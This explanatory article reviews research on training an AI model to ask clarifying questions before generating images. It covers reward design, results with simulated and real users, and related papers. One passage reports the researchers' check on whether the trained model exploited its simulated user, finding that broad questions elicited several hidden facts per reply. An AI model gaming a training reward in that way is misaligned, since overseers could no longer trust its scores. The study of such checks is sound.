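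One test photograph shows a road sign. The request includes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, and two birds on a light pole in daytime. It omits eight details: the sign is weathered, it has a black outline, it shows a black horse and buggy, the horse and buggy face right, the sky is blue, there is a tree, the light pole extends to the left, and the birds are sitting apart.

The assistant, Qwen3 8B, sees only the request. In training it asks one question per hidden fact, which makes eight in this example. Suppose it first asks what the sign shows. The simulated user, a language model with the full description, answers that it shows a black horse and buggy. If the assistant then asks whether the sign has any text, the user has no preference, because the description doesn't mention any. The user is instructed to answer only what the assistant asks and to decline questions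 that aren't about anything specific.

After the eighth reply, the assistant writes a complete description of the image, and another model runs the eight checks on it. If five pass, the reward is 5/8.

As with GRPO, each reward is compared with the group's average, here over 32 conversations about the same request. If the average is 0.5, this conversation scored 0.125 above it. A blue sky is easy to guess from "daytime", so it will appear in most of the 32 descriptions and raise the average, which means guessing it earns little. But the useless question about text still shares the credit, which per-question rewards are meant to prevent.

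### Why the final score measures total value

Let S₀ be the share of hidden facts that the assistant can expect to get right from the request alone, S₁ the share after the first answer, and so on. Each question is worth the improvement it brings, and when these improvements are added up, the steps in between cancel:

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) = Sₙ − S₀

Suppose the share is 0.125 at the start, 0.25 after the question about the sign, still 0.25 after the one about text, and 0.625 after the last. The improvements add up to 0.5, which is the final share minus the starting share (0.625 − 0.125). The starting share doesn't depend on the questions, so raising the final share raises the total value of information.

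This total also includes the value of a question that mainly prepares for another one, which agents that look only one question ahead miss. For example, the assistant needs to know there is a horse before it can sensibly ask which way the horse is facing.

The argument is approximate because it assumes that the assistant makes nearly the best use of the answers, that real users reply like the simulated one, and that users care about the share of facts recovered. The last assumption is the weakest, because the reward gives the tree the same weight as the horse and buggy. All the test conditions ranked in the same order when the facts were weighted by importance, but a language model chose those weights by estimating how much each fact would change the image. The training requests also don't say what the image is for, which can change which facts matter. In the researchers' example of a family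 at breakfast, the table matters more than the food if the image is for a furniture catalog.

The total also includes no deduction for asking questions. Adding a penalty for each question wouldn't have helped, because all 32 conversations about a request have the same number of questions. The penalty would lower every reward equally and leave the comparison with the average unchanged.

### Better questions, not better guesses

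The researchers trained one version with a patient simulated user, who answers every question, and another with an impatient one, who may stop at any point. The table shows the share of hidden facts each version recovered on the 78 test images. Some entries combine reported averages with reported differences between conditions.

| Questions | Simulated user | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
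|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 15% | 14% | 18% |
| One per hidden fact | Patient | 28% | 78% | 76% |
| One per hidden fact | Impatient | 28% | 69% | 66% |
| Assistant decides | Patient | 12% | 70% | 63% |
| Assistant decides | Impatient | 13% | 62% | 58% |

With one question per hidden fact, training with patient users raised the share of facts the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. The gain came from asking questions rather than learning what photographs usually contain, since without questions the assistant recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after. The untrained model needed about eight questions to recover each fact it couldn't have guessed, and the trained model needed about one and a half.

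The researchers also checked whether the trained assistant was exploiting the simulated user. Only 1% of the hidden facts in the replies were ones the assistant hadn't asked about. It had asked for 18% specifically and for 81% by topic, such as by asking about the background without mentioning the sky. The researchers intended each reply to contain at most one hidden fact, but 31% contained two or more. The assistant had evidently learned that broad questions can bring in several facts. That isn't necessarily a fault, since people can answer broad questions too, but a single "question" in these results may ask for several facts.

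Training with impatient users brought no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient. The researchers had hoped it would teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first. The equal weights may partly explain why it didn't, because when a tree earns the same reward as a horse, training does little to favor asking about the horse first. Each version was also trained only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

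### Learning what to ask but not when to stop

When the assistant could decide when to stop, it could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden facts, but it usually asked too few. With patient users, the patient-trained version asked 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden facts (about 8.6 on average), and the impatient-trained version asked 4.8 fewer. Across both kinds of user, recovery was 7 to 13 points lower than when the number of questions was fixed. After adjusting for the number of questions, the researchers found no significant difference, so asking too few questions probably explains most of the loss.

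The untrained model rarely asked anything when it had the choice, and training on good questions seems to have weakened that tendency without removing it. The lack of a penalty for asking might be expected to encourage too many questions, but the number of questions was fixed in training, so the assistant never practiced deciding when to stop.

Stopping early was a mistake by the study's measure, which didn't penalize questions, because asking more would have recovered more hidden facts. It might still be the right choice for a real user. With patient users, each skipped question would have recovered roughly 3 to 4.5% of the hidden facts, and some people would gladly give that up to avoid another question.

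Other training experiments also separate the two skills. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to gather evidence for trivia questions that require several lookups. The model wrote search queries rather than questions to a person, but it also had to decide when it had enough evidence. On one benchmark, training it only to prefer the more productive of two questions raised the share of evidence it found by 16.7 percentage points, but it stopped at 14% of the points where evidence was still missing. When trained only to continue while evidence was missing, it almost never stopped too early, but it found no more evidence than before training and usually kept asking after it had everything. With both kinds of training, it kept nearly all of the gain and rarely stopped too early, but it stopped only 43% of the time once it had all the evidence.

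Li and colleagues similarly needed a separate bonus to teach CIGAsk when to ask. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) go further and train that decision separately. Their assistant must work out which item in a shop a customer means. It gains 1 point for the right item, loses 1 for the wrong one and loses 0.1 for each question, and it can ask at most three. They first trained a model to imitate an ideal questioner, then froze it and trained a small "chooser" that picks between the model's next question and its best answer.

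Ordinary reinforcement learning, which also changes the question writer, often made the model worse at deciding when to stop asking. When an item required two questions, the imitating model asked exactly two 89% of the time, but this fell to 65% after training with ArCHer. In one of five runs with GRPO, the model mostly stopped asking second questions. The chooser asked the right number 85% of the time when two were needed. When three or more were needed, it did so 83% of the time, compared with 67% for the imitating model. Its average reward was only slightly higher than the imitating model's (0.940 against 0.938), so its benefit was mainly in avoiding the damage done by ordinary reinforcement learning.

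The chooser also had an easy rule to learn, which was to keep asking while more than one item fits. If two items are equally likely, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one leads to 0.9. With such a small penalty for asking, stopping is never the better choice while a question could still remove doubt. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the chooser could weigh a modest benefit against a large penalty.

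*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to teaching that trade-off. The prompt states a penalty for each question and for each word of the final answer, and the reward is accuracy, on a scale of 0 to 100, minus both penalties. In training, the penalty per question was 0, 2 or 20 points. The trained model, based on Gemma 2 9B, asked less as the penalty rose, even at values it hadn't seen in training. Without this training, the same model didn't adjust properly, and on one set of trivia questions it asked more when the penalty rose. But each conversation allowed only one question, so the model learned whether to ask, not when to stop asking. The image assistant would need both a penalty for each question and conversations of different lengths.

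### The study with people

The researchers tested the patient-trained assistant on people in a preregistered study. They analyzed 456 rounds from 76 participants, who each did three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping earlier if they chose. The assistant then wrote a description, and an image model drew it once. The researchers relaxed the planned minimum session time from 30 minutes to 25, which affected three people.

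| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Tokens the assistant generated | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in similarity, description to reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained assistant produced better matches with fewer questions and in less time, but the questions and answers were longer. The untrained model tended to ask questions like "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained one tended to begin with phrases such as "What specific details should be included". A broad question leaves more work to the user, who has to decide what to mention.

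The time saved came from answering fewer questions, each of which took about 46 seconds. Rounds with the same number of answers took about equally long with either model. Exchanges with the trained model were wordier, but it generated far fewer tokens, and the shorter wait may have made up for the extra length.

It is less clear why people stopped sooner. The researchers suggest that participants stopped once they felt they had conveyed enough, which would make the lower number a sign of success. But longer questions may also have worn them out faster. The study didn't measure satisfaction or perceived effort, and the research on interruptions shows that time is a poor measure of either.

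### How small the gains are

A model converts each text or image into a long list of numbers, and the similarity score compares the directions of two such lists. Identical images score 1. The gain is how much more similar the final image is to the photograph than an image made from the participant's first request. Training nearly doubled this gain, but the increase was only about 0.007. Nobody rated the images, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice it.

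The paper highlights advantages of 0.014 for images and 0.034 for descriptions, which come from comparing rounds with the same number of answers. This adjustment is debatable because training also changed how soon people stopped answering, so someone who quits after three questions with one model may not be comparable to someone who does so with the other. Without the adjustment, the advantages are about half as large but still statistically significant.

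One measure, similarity to the photographs, got worse. The final descriptions scored lower than the participants' own requests, by about 0.020 for the untrained model and 0.010 for the trained one. The researchers suspect that comparisons between text and images are sensitive to the length of the text.

With simulated users, training improved the match between images by about 0.05, several times more than with people. One reason is that people left out less. Their requests had a median of 74 words, and nobody had deliberately removed the important facts. People also answered fewer questions. Simulated users may be easier to work with, too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that agents in customer service tests succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

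### A weak baseline and a fixed target

Both tests compare the trained model only with the same 8-billion-parameter model before training, which asked poor questions. A stronger model might do as well without special training, and nobody has yet shown otherwise for images. *Asking What Matters* includes a comparison with a stronger model for software tasks, where a trained 8-billion-parameter model solved as many incomplete requests as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The image researchers describe their method as general but tested it only on images.

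The study with people doesn't test the assistant's weakest skill either, which is deciding when to stop asking questions. The assistant kept asking until the participant stopped it or it reached the limit.

They also had the photograph in front of them throughout, so they could answer a broad question about the background by looking at it, which is much easier than answering from a vague idea. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, tested a different assistant on 128 people who came up with their own ideas within a given theme. This assistant needed no special training and chose questions by combining the entropy of the likely answers with an estimate of how much each feature mattered. It showed the options as sample images, so people could usually answer with a click.

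The assistant's users gave 19.8% higher ratings for how well the images matched their intentions than people who wrote and revised their prompts by hand, with no significant difference in reported workload. Users found 53% of the assistant's questions useful. These ratings are better evidence of what users want than similarity scores are, but the study compared asking questions with asking none, not with asking worse questions.

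Some of those users didn't know what they wanted until the assistant asked. One began with a 21-word request for a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed, and ended with a 160-word description that included pastel murals, pop art and lights under the bed. An assistant trained to recover hidden details gets no practice with such choices, because in its training the user's intent is complete before the first question.
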